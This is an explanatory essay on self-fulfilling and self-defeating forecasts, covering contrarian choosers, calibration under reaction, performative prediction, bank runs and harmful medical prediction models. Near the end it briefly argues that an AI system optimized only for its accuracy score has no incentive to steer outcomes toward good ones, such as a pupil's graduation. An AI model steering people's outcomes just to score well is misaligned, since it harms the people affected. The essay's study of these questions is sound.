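Scriven used himself as an example of how people can defy a public prediction. Someone announces which way they predict he will turn his head, and he turns it the other way. Repeating this ten times addresses a sceptic's objection that the predictor merely guessed wrong, and that Scriven could not have defied the prediction an all-knowing psychologist would have made. Each guess between left and right has an even chance of matching the psychologist's prediction, so the chance that none of the ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024.

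Scriven then tried to prove that even a private forecast can be impossible. Suppose the chooser has all the predictor's information and can draw every conclusion from it before choosing. If the information implied that the chooser would go left, the chooser could work this out too, and would go right. The information must therefore either include a mistake or imply no prediction. Scriven thought this more serious than the failure of an announced forecast because secrecy doesn't help. He added that a computer could play the chooser's part, since the motive is easy to program.

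In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof assumes the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's own calculations, and the chooser has to repeat the predictor's calculations. Suppose instead that each needs one second more than the other has, so that no pair of times allows both to finish. If the predictor has ten seconds and the chooser has eight, the predictor finishes and is right, because the chooser can't discover the prediction in time. If the chooser has ten and the predictor has eight, the predictor can only guess.

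Lewis and Richardson concluded that for any predictor there may be a chooser too quick to predict, and for any chooser there may be a quicker predictor, but that Scriven had not found a chooser whom nobody could predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time wouldn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time as well, and then neither would finish unless Scriven's hidden premise were true.

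This reply defends only private forecasts. Lewis and Richardson accept that choosers who learn the prediction in time will defy it. Some readers suggest that the predictor should reverse the first answer, since the chooser always does the opposite. Lewis and Richardson point out that the chooser acts against the final prediction, however many times the predictor has reversed it.

Scriven claimed that a contrapredictive person can also defeat forecasts given as percentages. If the predictor says the person will go left on 30% of occasions, the person goes left on 70%. But this rule fails at 50%, where the opposite percentage is also 50%. To defeat every percentage, the person has to switch abruptly, for example by always going left after a forecast of 50% or less and never after a higher one. The fixed-point argument shows that any response without a jump would leave some percentage correct.

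A person who is the sole subject of a forecast controls the whole outcome, while one contrarian in an electorate of a million controls only one vote. That is enough to spoil a forecast meant to be exact to the last vote, but not a forecast of 57.1%. The rich voter Scriven imagined would have to move about 5,000 votes to spoil a forecast meant to be right only to the nearest percentage point. One person can still falsify some forecasts about groups, such as a forecast that a vote will be unanimous. Scriven noted that other forecasts fail only if people collude.

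A large number of contrarians can defeat a forecast without colluding if it prompts them all to vote the same way. Suppose that a tenth of the electorate always votes against the predicted winner, while 47% votes for A and 43% for B whatever the forecast. If the pollster says A will win, B wins with 53%. If the pollster says B will win, A wins with 57%. These contrarians all switch their votes at the same threshold, like the supporters who desert A at 50%. If A had 52% without them, A would win after any forecast, and a pollster could correctly forecast 52%.

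### Forecasts that reveal what the forecaster knows

Grunberg and Modigliani's result for prices faces another difficulty when the future is uncertain. No forecast can then be right every time, but a statistically correct one gives the right probabilities or averages for the data it is based on. Jordan proved in 1980 that when people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on "a very narrow class of data".

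Using more data can make a correct forecast impossible. One possible reason is that people learn from the forecast what the forecaster knows. The earlier crop market can illustrate this, though it is much simpler than Jordan's economies. Suppose buyers now pay 100 − Q per unit in a cool summer and 120 − Q in a hot one, where Q is the size of the crop. Growers still plan 1.5 units for every unit of price they expect, but they plan 20 more units if they know the summer will be hot, because heat makes the crop cheaper to grow, and 10 more if they think both kinds of summer are equally likely. Only the forecaster knows which kind is coming, but the growers know how the forecaster makes forecasts.

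| What the forecaster publishes | What growers learn | Price in a hot summer | Price in a cool summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 every year | Nothing about the weather | 50 | 30 |
| 50 before a hot summer, 30 before a cool one | The weather | 25 | 55 |

If the forecaster publishes different prices for the two kinds of summer, the growers can tell which is coming. Once they know, 40 is the only correct forecast in either kind. If the forecaster instead publishes 40 every year, the growers learn nothing about the weather, and the price is 50 or 30. So there is no correct way to forecast the price from the weather. A forecaster who knew nothing about the weather could publish 40 every year and be right on average, which is the best possible without that information.

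The forecaster in this example could solve the problem by announcing the weather as well as the price. Growers would then plan 80 units for a hot summer or 60 for a cool one, and the price would be 40 in either case. The forecaster could also let growers infer the weather from the price forecast, by publishing 40.01 before hot summers and 39.99 before cool ones. These forecasts would be wrong by only 0.025.

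### A bar with no correct forecast

Forecasts of whether an event will happen can fail even when people's thresholds are spread out evenly. Suppose a bar has 100 regulars and is crowded if 50 or more of them come. Every afternoon the owner publishes the chance of a crowd. One regular stays home if the published chance is above 0%, another if it is above 1%, and so on up to 99%. If the owner publishes 50%, 50 regulars come and the bar is crowded, but at 51% only 49 come and it is not.

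A published chance of 50% or less therefore guarantees a crowd, and any higher figure prevents one. No figure is correct, and the owner's smallest possible error is 50 points. Attendance changes by only one regular at a time, but the chance of a crowd jumps from 100% to 0%. For the same reason, a pollster may be able to publish a correct vote share for a candidate when no correct probability of victory exists.

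Randomness in the outcome can remove the jump. Suppose a coach party of 1 to 20 people also visits every evening, with each size equally likely, and the bar counts as crowded with 61 people or more. If the owner publishes 50%, then 50 regulars come, and the bar is crowded when the party has at least 11 people, which happens half the time. The forecast is therefore correct.

### Choosing the forecast at random

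Without the coach party, the owner can still randomise the forecast. Suppose the owner tosses a coin each afternoon and publishes 50% after heads and 51% after tails. The bar is crowded only on the nights with a forecast of 50%, which is half of all nights. The average forecast is 50.5%, only half a point too high. Using 50% and 50.1% instead would reduce the gap to a twentieth of a point.

Perdomo traces the study of calibration in repeated forecasting to 1998 work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. They showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run, even against an opponent who tries to make the forecasts fail. In their setting, the opponent may know the probability that the forecaster will choose each figure, but doesn't see the chosen figure before fixing the outcome. The bar's customers, however, hear the figure before they decide, and they come if it is 50%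 but stay away if it is 51%.

An obvious objection is that the owner is not calibrated in the ordinary sense. The bar is always crowded after a forecast of 50% and never after a forecast of 51%. Each forecast is therefore wrong by about 50 points every time, and the errors cancel only when the two kinds of night are combined.

Whether the randomised forecast is accurate therefore depends on how finely people test it. Perdomo describes a test as a function c that gives each night a weight, which may depend on the forecast p. The outcome y is 1 if the bar is crowded and 0 if it is not. The forecaster passes if the average of

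c(p)(y − p)

over all nights is close to zero. If every night has a weight of 1, this is the gap between the share of crowded nights and the average forecast, which is half a point. If the 50% nights have a weight of 1 and all others 0, the average is 25 points, because the forecast is wrong by 50 points on the half of nights that count. The owner clearly fails this test.

Some tests fall in between, with weights that change gradually with the forecast. Suppose the weight falls steadily from 1 for a forecast of 45% to 0 for a forecast of 55%. If the owner uses 50% and 51%, the weighted error is 2.3 points. Switching to 50% and 50.1% reduces it to about 0.2. By bringing the two figures closer together, the owner can make the weighted errors as small as desired on any fixed, finite list of such tests.

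Perdomo proves this kind of guarantee for reactions in general, using an algorithm by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues that learns from experience what to publish. Simon's proof required voters' reactions to be continuous. In Perdomo's proof, the reaction function may jump anywhere, as long as the outcomes are bounded, but the weights used to check the forecasts have to be continuous in the forecast.

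Many ordinary checks treat nearby forecasts alike. Someone who rounds every forecast to the nearest ten would put 50% and 51% in the same group, find that the bar was crowded on half of those nights, and see no problem. Grouping forecasts from 41% to 50% and from 51% to 60% would reveal the problem. But an owner who knew the groups in advance could choose two figures from the same group, so the test would mean little.

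Regular customers may also notice that a forecast of 50% always means a crowd. They would then have a better forecast than the owner's, and those who disliked crowds would stay at home on those nights. If enough of them did this, the reaction function would change, and the owner would have to find new figures. The guarantee depends on people continuing to react to each figure in the same way.

Randomising also helps little with an event that happens only once. In the election where A's supporters desert at 50%, the pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%. Over many such elections the errors would nearly cancel, but each forecast would still be wrong by about five points.

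## How a forecaster can find the correct forecast

According to Klein, Simon later argued that the theory of rational expectations proves that a best fixed-point forecast exists but gives no procedure for making one, and so cannot rid economics of uncertainty. In *Bounded Rationality in Social Science* (2000), Simon also complained that the theory assumes that everyone has the same model of the economy, agrees on where its equilibrium lies, and calculates as though the economy would reach it at once. His objection that the theory gives no procedure applies equally to the 1954 proofs, including his own.

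Laboratory markets sometimes reach their equilibrium price and sometimes move far from it. Simple trading programs that sell at any price above a floor or buy at any price below a ceiling usually bring a market to equilibrium, though none of them calculates the equilibrium price. In other experiments, people knew in advance what the goods they traded would be worth at the end of the week, but they still bid prices up to several times that value by midweek, and then the market crashed.

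A forecaster who knows the reaction function R can solve P = R(P) directly. Finding the solution is harder if the forecaster can learn about R only by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes.

### Correcting a forecast by its outcome

In the crop market where growers fully believe the forecast, R(P) = 100 − 1.5P and the correct public forecast is 40. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know this formula and publishes each year's price as the next year's forecast. If the first forecast is 50, the next three are 25, 62.5 and 6.25. These are the same widening swings as when growers expected last year's price.

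If the forecaster instead publishes the average of the last forecast and the price that followed it, the forecasts are 50, 37.5, 40.6 and 39.8. They approach 40 even though the growers react as before.

The slope of R explains the difference. Let s be the slope where the curve crosses the diagonal, and suppose the forecaster moves a fraction w of the way from the last forecast to the outcome. If the last forecast was too high by a small amount e, the outcome differs from the correct forecast by s × e, so the new forecast differs from it by

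(1 − w)e + wse = [1 − w(1 − s)]e.

The forecasts converge on the correct one if the factor in square brackets is between −1 and 1. In the crop market, s is −1.5, so copying the latest price (w = 1) multiplies the error by −1.5, while averaging (w = ½) multiplies it by −0.25. Any w below 0.8 works. Copying works only if the slope is between −1 and 1, but a forecaster facing a steeper falling curve can always reach the correct forecast by using a small enough w.

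Smaller steps don't help where the curve rises more steeply than the diagonal. In the earlier election with a strong bandwagon effect, forecasts of 37%, 48% and 67% were all correct. If the pollster publishes 49%, the candidate gets 50%, so any correction towards the outcome moves the forecast away from 48%. Repeated corrections end at 67% if they start above 48%, and at 37% if they start below it. According to *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, the fixed point reached by an AI system that reports probabilities also depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds.

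When the forecast is a single number, the forecaster can also use a search that works at any slope. Suppose the forecast is 50 and the price comes in below it. Some correct forecast then lies below 50, so the forecaster tries 25 the next year. If the price comes in above 25, a correct forecast lies between 25 and 50, and the next try is 37.5. Each year's forecast halves the range, so seven forecasts narrow it from 100 units to less than one.

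But halving can fail when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the range has narrowed to 37.5–43.75 and the forecaster publishes the midpoint, 40.6. In normal weather the price would be 39.1, but a poor harvest adds 2, and the price is 41.1. The forecaster wrongly concludes that the correct forecast is above 40.6 and discards the half of the range that contains it.

Publishing the average of all past prices avoids this. If the forecaster starts again from 50 and weather has no effect, the forecasts are 50, 25, 43.75, 40.6 and 40.2. Each new forecast moves from the previous one toward the latest price, going all the way to the first price, halfway to the second and a third of the way to the third. As these steps shrink, a single bad harvest affects the forecast less and less.

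### Growers who learn from past prices

Growers can make these corrections themselves, and economists studied that case first. They called the resulting price swings cobwebs, after the pattern the swings trace on a graph of supply and demand. Poitras describes how cobweb theorists, starting in 1930, first assumed that growers expect last year's price to repeat, then that growers correct part of their last error, and then that growers have rational expectations.

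In the classical theory, prices settle only if demand responds more strongly to price than supply does. The crop market does not meet this condition, because each one-unit rise in price leads buyers to take one unit less and growers to plan 1.5 units more. But *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, by Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad, shows that the condition is not always necessary when growers forecast from a longer run of prices. If growers in the crop market expect the average of the last two years' prices, the price swings shrink by about 13% a year on average. Longer delays between planting and selling do not necessarily make prices unstable, though very long ones produce cycles of constant size.

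Rothschild (1964), in *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting*, added published forecasts to the cobweb model. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that the price approaches equilibrium in shrinking swings if the forecast is exactly right and the market meets certain stability conditions. If the forecast is wrong, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether people believe the forecast fully or only in part.

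The crop market can illustrate both results. Suppose growers give half weight to the forecast and half to last year's price, which starts at 50. If the forecaster publishes 40 every year, the next prices are 32.5, 45.6 and 35.8, and they settle at 40. If the forecaster publishes 50 every year, the price settles at 35.7, so the forecast stays about 14 too high even though the price is steady. The growers' learning cannot remove this error while they keep giving the forecast half weight, so the forecaster has to revise the figure.

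### Retraining a model

Machine-learning engineers face the same problem when a model's predictions change the data they later train it on. A bank's model of loan defaults, for example, leads applicants to change their finances, so the bank's next applicants differ from those in its training data. Perdomo and three colleagues founded the study of such cases, called performative prediction, in 2020. Their central tool is a map from each setting of a model's parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) to the distribution of data D(θ) that appears once the model is in use.

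*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes retraining the model as the usual response. The bank fits a new model to the new data, uses it, collects more data and fits again. If this process converges, it reaches a performatively stable model, which means that no other model predicts better on the data that this model brings about. When the forecast is a single number and the model is trained to minimise squared error, training picks the average outcome, so retraining on the latest data is the same as publishing last year's price.

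The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants measure how the data and the training respond to change:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance their points must travel to turn one set into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss curve changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit. The loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise.
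- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curve bends. The curve must be shaped like a bowl, with its slope rising by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters.

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss curve by at most βε, which moves the curve's minimum by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is less than 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before. When the forecast is a single number and the loss is squared error, β equals γ, so ε must be below 1. This is the same as the slope condition for copying the latest price. The crop market has an ε of 1.5, so it does not meet this condition.

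Retraining on all the data collected so far would solve the problem there, since it amounts to publishing the average of all past prices. It would not help much where people act on a threshold. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and follow up those at high risk. Suppose a hospital follows up a group of patients if their predicted risk is above 20%. With follow-up, 10% of them return, and without it, 30% do. If the model predicts 30%, the hospital follows up and the rate is 10%. The retrained model then predicts 10%, the follow-up stops and the rate returns to 30%. Neither prediction comes true, and no value of ε describes this reaction, because even a tiny change in the prediction moves the rate by 20 points if it crosses the threshold.

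### Learning from published forecasts

Perdomo's method works despite such thresholds. The forecaster publishes a forecast p between 0 and 1, sees the outcome y, and repeats. The aim is for the forecasts to pass a list of weighted tests like those applied to the bar owner's forecasts. The weights may also depend on what the forecaster knows about each case, so a test can check one group of patients or one kind of road separately. Passing such tests is called multicalibration.

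Perdomo's main step is to replace this problem with one that looks harder. In online calibration, the forecaster plays against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome and may try to make the forecast wrong. Several algorithms keep the forecaster's weighted errors small against every such opponent. A public that reacts through R is one of these opponents, since it responds to each forecast by a fixed rule, so the same algorithms also keep the weighted errors small when the public determines the outcome.

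The algorithm by Vovk and colleagues that Perdomo uses, called K29, is one of these. It needs a measure of how similar two forecasts are, which must vary continuously with the forecasts. A simple choice is one minus the gap between them. Each round has three steps:

1. For every figure p that the forecaster could publish, add up all past errors, weighting each by the similarity between p and the forecast published then. Call the total S(p). If S(p) is positive, past forecasts close to p were mostly too low.
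2. If S(1) is zero or positive, publish 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, publish 0.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeated halving and publish it.

The halving in the third step is calculated from errors already recorded, so it requires no further rounds and isn't disrupted by a bad harvest as the earlier search was.

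The table shows K29 applied to the crop market and to the bar that is crowded whenever its owner publishes a chance of 50% or less. Crop prices are divided by 100 for the calculation.

| Round | Price forecast | Price | Published chance of a crowd | Crowded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% | No |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0% | Yes |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 70% | No |
| 5 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 47% | Yes |
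| 6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 62% | No |

In the crop market, K29 reaches the correct forecast in six rounds, although copying the latest price leads away from it. The bar has no correct forecast, so K29's forecasts keep crossing the 50% threshold. Those above it get closer to it, falling to 59% in round 8 and 57% in round 10. K29 thus produces by itself something like the mixture of forecasts just below and just above 50% that the owner could have produced by tossing a coin.

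### Why the errors shrink

The proof is short when the forecaster has a finite list of m tests with weights between −1 and 1. For each test, keep a running total of the weighted errors, c(p)(y − p). Square each total and add the squares together to get V. K29 then measures the similarity of two forecasts by multiplying their weights on each test and adding up the products. With this choice, S(p) is the sum of the running totals, each multiplied by that test's weight at p, and one more round changes V by

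2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)² × (the sum of the squared weights).

K29 chooses p so that the first term is never positive. In the third step, S(p) is zero, so the term is zero. If K29 publishes 1 in the second step, S(1) is at least zero and y − 1 is at most zero, so their product can't be positive. Similar reasoning applies if it publishes 0.

The second term is at most m. After n rounds, V is therefore at most mn, and no running total can exceed √(mn). Dividing by n gives an average weighted error of at most √(m/n).

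The argument does not use R, so the reaction can be discontinuous. Only S has to be continuous, so that it has a zero. The forecaster makes S continuous by choosing continuous tests.

Perdomo then turns the record of the game into a forecasting method for later use. K29 in effect produces a new forecasting rule each round. The forecaster stores all n of them and, for each later case, picks one at random and publishes its forecast. In the crop market nobody would bother, because it is easier to keep publishing 40, but the bar needs the mixture. The step from past cases to new ones adds a second error, at most

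4√[(log m + log(1/δ))/n],

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the sample was unlucky. Both errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving them takes four times as many. No method can do better in general. Even if nobody reacts to forecasts, estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event from n cases leaves an error of this order.

### What the method requires

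The guarantee can require many rounds. With ten tests and a 5% chance of failure, the two errors together are at most about four percentage points after 100,000 rounds, and just over one point after a million. The errors in the crop market were far smaller than these limits. A navigation service could collect a million outcomes quickly, but an economist who forecasts one harvest a year will never come near that number. Computation is less of an obstacle, since it grows with the number of tests and the square of the number of rounds.

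People must also keep reacting to forecasts in the same way for the stored rules to work on new cases. K29's guarantee for past rounds holds even if people's reactions change, but it covers only the record as a whole, so forecasts that were too low for years and then too high for years could pass every test.

Outcomes must stay within known limits, because otherwise one enormous error could outweigh any number of good rounds. The forecast can change the outcome, but it must not change the information the forecaster starts from. A pupil's past grades meet this condition, since a prediction that the pupil will fail to graduate can't change them. The bank's data does not, because applicants alter the figures that the model uses.

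Within these limits, the algorithm is considerably better than repeated retraining. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts that pass a suitable list of tests are also performatively stable under squared error. Earlier methods for reaching stability generally required the data to respond smoothly to the model, which ruled out cases such as schools giving extra help to pupils below a cutoff. A stable model may still be far less accurate than the best one available.

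How fast people react also matters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works. The basic theory assumes that the forecaster waits for the reaction to finish. Brown and colleagues instead let the data depend on both the model and the data's previous state, and looked for models suited to the period before the data settle.

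Slow reactions can help the forecaster. On the earlier road with R(P) = 90 − 1.25P, repeatedly publishing the latest delay made the delay alternate endlessly between 0 and 90 minutes. Suppose drivers complete only half of their adjustment before the next bulletin. Each new delay is then the average of the last one and the one that full adjustment would produce, so the forecaster doesn't need to do any averaging. Starting from 50, the delays are 38.75 and 40.2, and they soon settle at 40.

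A forecaster with a good simulation of the public can do all this and publish only the final forecast, but few forecasters have one. According to the survey, no known data set records how real populations responded to a series of different models, so researchers use invented reactions in their experiments, often adding them to real but static data. The theorems hold whenever their assumptions do, but there is little evidence on how often real audiences meet those assumptions.

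### Many forecasts at once

Averaging can work for several forecasts together. In the market for wheat and barley, the only forecasts that come true together are 48 for wheat and 40 for barley. A forecaster who starts at 60 and 50 and repeatedly averages each forecast with its outcome gets 47.5 and 40.5, then 48.25 and 39.75. If reactions are proportional, as they are in this market, a forecaster who knows R can also solve the equations directly, even for hundreds of prices. If every change in a bulletin changes the outcomes by at most half as much, using the outcomes as the next forecast ten times in a row cuts the error at least a thousandfold, however many numbers the bulletin contains.

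Without such structure, finding a fixed point can take a very large number of evaluations. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that for any method that learns about a continuous function only by evaluating it, this number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Chen and Deng later showed that, for accuracy to one part in a hundred, each additional variable can multiply the number by about a hundred. These results count evaluations, so they do not depend on any unproved assumption about computing. They apply to a forecaster who learns about R only by publishing bulletins, who in the worst case could need more bulletins than anyone could publish to get a forecast for twenty roads right.

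K29 avoids this computation by solving an easier problem. A forecaster can run it separately on each of the twenty roads, because its guarantee allows the delay on one road to depend on anything, including the forecasts for the other nineteen. Each road's forecasts then pass their tests in the long run, with twenty times the computation needed for one road. But the errors only have to balance over many days, so the twenty forecasts in a bulletin may never all come true on the same day.

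## Several correct forecasts, and accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecaster who follows the methods above may stop at any forecast that matches its outcome. The earlier election with a strong bandwagon effect had three such forecasts, so the pollster could choose the winner by choosing which one to publish.

Suppose candidate A gets 30% of the vote after any forecast of 40% or less, and 70% after any forecast of 60% or more. For forecasts between 40% and 60%, A's vote rises by two points for each point the forecast rises. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% would then all be correct.

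Unlike an error in publishing the 50% forecast, an error in publishing the 30% or 70% forecast need not change A's share of the vote. If the pollster means to publish 70% but prints 65%, A still gets 70%.

A second pollster can also make an otherwise correct forecast wrong. If two equally trusted pollsters publish 30% and 70%, and voters react to the average, A gets 50%. Both forecasts are then wrong by 20 points, although either would have been correct if published alone.

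### Why a sound bank can have a run

Merton's bank failed because of a false rumour, but his story doesn't explain why a sound bank is vulnerable to runs. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained this in 1983 with what became the standard model of bank runs.

In an example with invented figures, a bank takes $100 from each of 100 depositors and invests it in projects that double the money in two years but return only the original sum if the bank sells them after one. Twenty depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. To protect them, the bank promises $120 to anyone who withdraws then. If only those 20 withdraw, the bank pays out $2,400 and keeps $7,600 invested, which doubles to $15,200. The 80 who wait get $190 each.

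But waiting pays only if enough others wait. If 67 depositors withdraw after a year, the bank has $1,960 left, which doubles to $3,920, or about $119 for each of the other 33. They would have done better to take the $120. Anyone who expects that many withdrawals should therefore withdraw too, and if all 100 try, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 of them.

There are thus two correct forecasts, 20 withdrawals and 100. If depositors believe a forecast of 66 or fewer, only the 20 who need their money withdraw, and if they believe a higher one, all 100 do. Diamond and Dybvig listed a negative government forecast among the things that might set off a run.

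The promise of $120 makes the run possible. If the bank promised only $100, everyone who waited would get $200 however many left early, so nobody would have a reason to run. But the 20 people who need their money early would earn nothing on it. The bank could instead announce that it will stop paying after 20 withdrawals, which guarantees $190 to those who wait. This works only if the bank knows how many people will really need their money early. Deposit insurance doesn't require that knowledge, and in the model a credible promise to insure deposits prevents the run, so the insurer never has to pay for one.

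Palacio-Vera compares depositors to players in the Assurance Game, where each of two people wants to cooperate if the other does. It is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate, and also for both to refuse. In the bank example, unlike the election, everyone prefers the same one of the two correct forecasts.

### Stable and optimal predictions

When outcomes are uncertain, a correct forecast may also be much less accurate than another the forecaster could have published. Researchers in performative prediction therefore distinguish performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A model is stable if no other model has lower error on the data that results from using it. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that would result from using that model.

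In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model brings about give no reason to change it. An engineer can check stability by training a new model on the current data and seeing whether it does better. Optimality is harder to check, because it requires knowing what data every other model would bring about. A stable model need not be optimal, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that an optimal model need not be stable.

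Squared error shows where the difference comes from. If a forecaster publishes the probability P and the event then has probability q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (P − q)².

A correct forecast makes the second term zero. The first term measures how uncertain the event is and is largest when q is one half. A forecaster can reduce it only by publishing a forecast that makes the event more certain to happen or more certain not to.

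Perdomo gives an example in which this matters a great deal. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster can do what the bar owner did and choose at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure. These forecasts come very close to passing any given continuous test of calibration.

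But they are useless to anyone who wants to know whether the event will happen. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss. If the forecaster publishes 0% instead, the event happens 1% of the time and the expected squared error is 0.01. Publishing 100% gives the same error.

Every forecast in this example is wrong by one percentage point, so the forecast of 0% is also as close to the true probability as the forecasts near 50%. The forecasts near 50% appear calibrated only because their errors cancel out.

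A forecaster who had only published figures near 50% would not discover this from the data. Half the events happened, so a forecast of 0% would have had an error of about 0.50 on those records, twice that of the published forecasts. But publishing 0% changes the data and reduces the error to 0.01. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for improving a model's fit to existing data and "steering" for changing the data to suit the model.

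Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them, but accuracy alone doesn't determine which way to steer. If the event is a pupil's graduation, a forecast of 0% almost ensures failure and a forecast of 100% almost ensures success. Both have the same squared error, so optimizing an AI system only for its score would give it no incentive to make the second forecast over the first. Perdomo notes that the scoring rule can reward good outcomes instead, though someone then has to decide which outcomes are good. The example is extreme, since few people's prospects depend so heavily on a forecast.

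### Medical models that harm patients and still look accurate

Doctors use prediction models to decide whom to treat, so the predictions can affect who survives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment was helping.

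Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Survival with slow-growing tumours | Survival with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The last column shows a common measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from those who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's score rises because the patients forecast to do badly now do worse.

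Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with one treatment and two groups of patients. They make three assumptions:

- Before the hospital had the model, it treated everyone or no one.
- It now treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

If the model predicts a good outcome such as survival, and the treatment harms neither group, then the AUC cannot fall. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling whenever its AUC stays the same or rises, which is a looser definition than Merton's. The model is also harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the excluded group benefited from treatment. These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so high accuracy there does not guarantee that using the model will help.

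The reverse can happen when doctors treat patients at high risk. Suppose that, without treatment, 30% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group would have heart attacks, and that a drug halves the risk in the first group. If doctors use a model to identify the first group and give them the drug, the model's AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

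Checking calibration would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if it leaves treatment unchanged, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration both before and after a model's introduction is therefore a bad sign if the model was meant to improve treatment. They note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which is the ability to separate patients by outcome and is measured by the AUC.

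Retraining would remove even this warning. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would go on refusing them treatment. The forecast would be correct, since 20% would survive, but the patients would be no better off.

Two different forecasts can also be correct for the same patients. Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital treats them and 40% survive. If it predicts 20%, the hospital doesn't treat them and 20% survive. A model trained where doctors had never treated such patients would predict 20%, and the hospital would then withhold treatment, making the prediction correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn of this danger for groups that have received poor care in the past.

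In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur under ordinary conditions, but the simulations don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals. Doctors do use predictions the way the example requires. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, one purpose of the Manchester score is to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

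Intensive care may be another case. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their recorded survival may get worse. The machines might improve enough to save some of them, but nobody would find out, because these patients would never be connected to one.

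A prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether a treatment works even if it doesn't change who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still follows from their decision, so they can't tell from the death whether treatment would have worked.

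*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data, and the remaining patients may be unusual, since doctors who treat someone against a model's advice often have a reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment, because doctors can't use a prediction based on past practice to judge what changing the treatment would do.

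### Forecasters who gain influence

The harm a forecast can do depends on how many people act on it, and past success may increase that number. When a forecast comes true, people trust the forecaster more, which gives the next forecast more influence. The sociologist Richard Henshel called this a "prestige loop", which *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) identifies as the key concept in his work on social prediction.

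If people follow forecasts, this extra influence also makes the next forecast more accurate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance without a forecast, and a forecaster publishes 60%. If people's response moves the chance halfway to the forecast, it becomes 55%. If the forecaster's reputation grows until people's response moves the chance four fifths of the way, the same forecast raises it to 58%. The error shrinks from five points to two, even though the forecaster knows no more about the event than before.

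Where people react against forecasts, prestige can have the opposite effect. In the earlier crop market, a forecaster whom growers ignore can publish a price of 25 and be right. If growers then give the next forecast half weight because the first was right, publishing 25 again leads to a price of 43.75. The forecaster may then lose the growers' trust because of that error.

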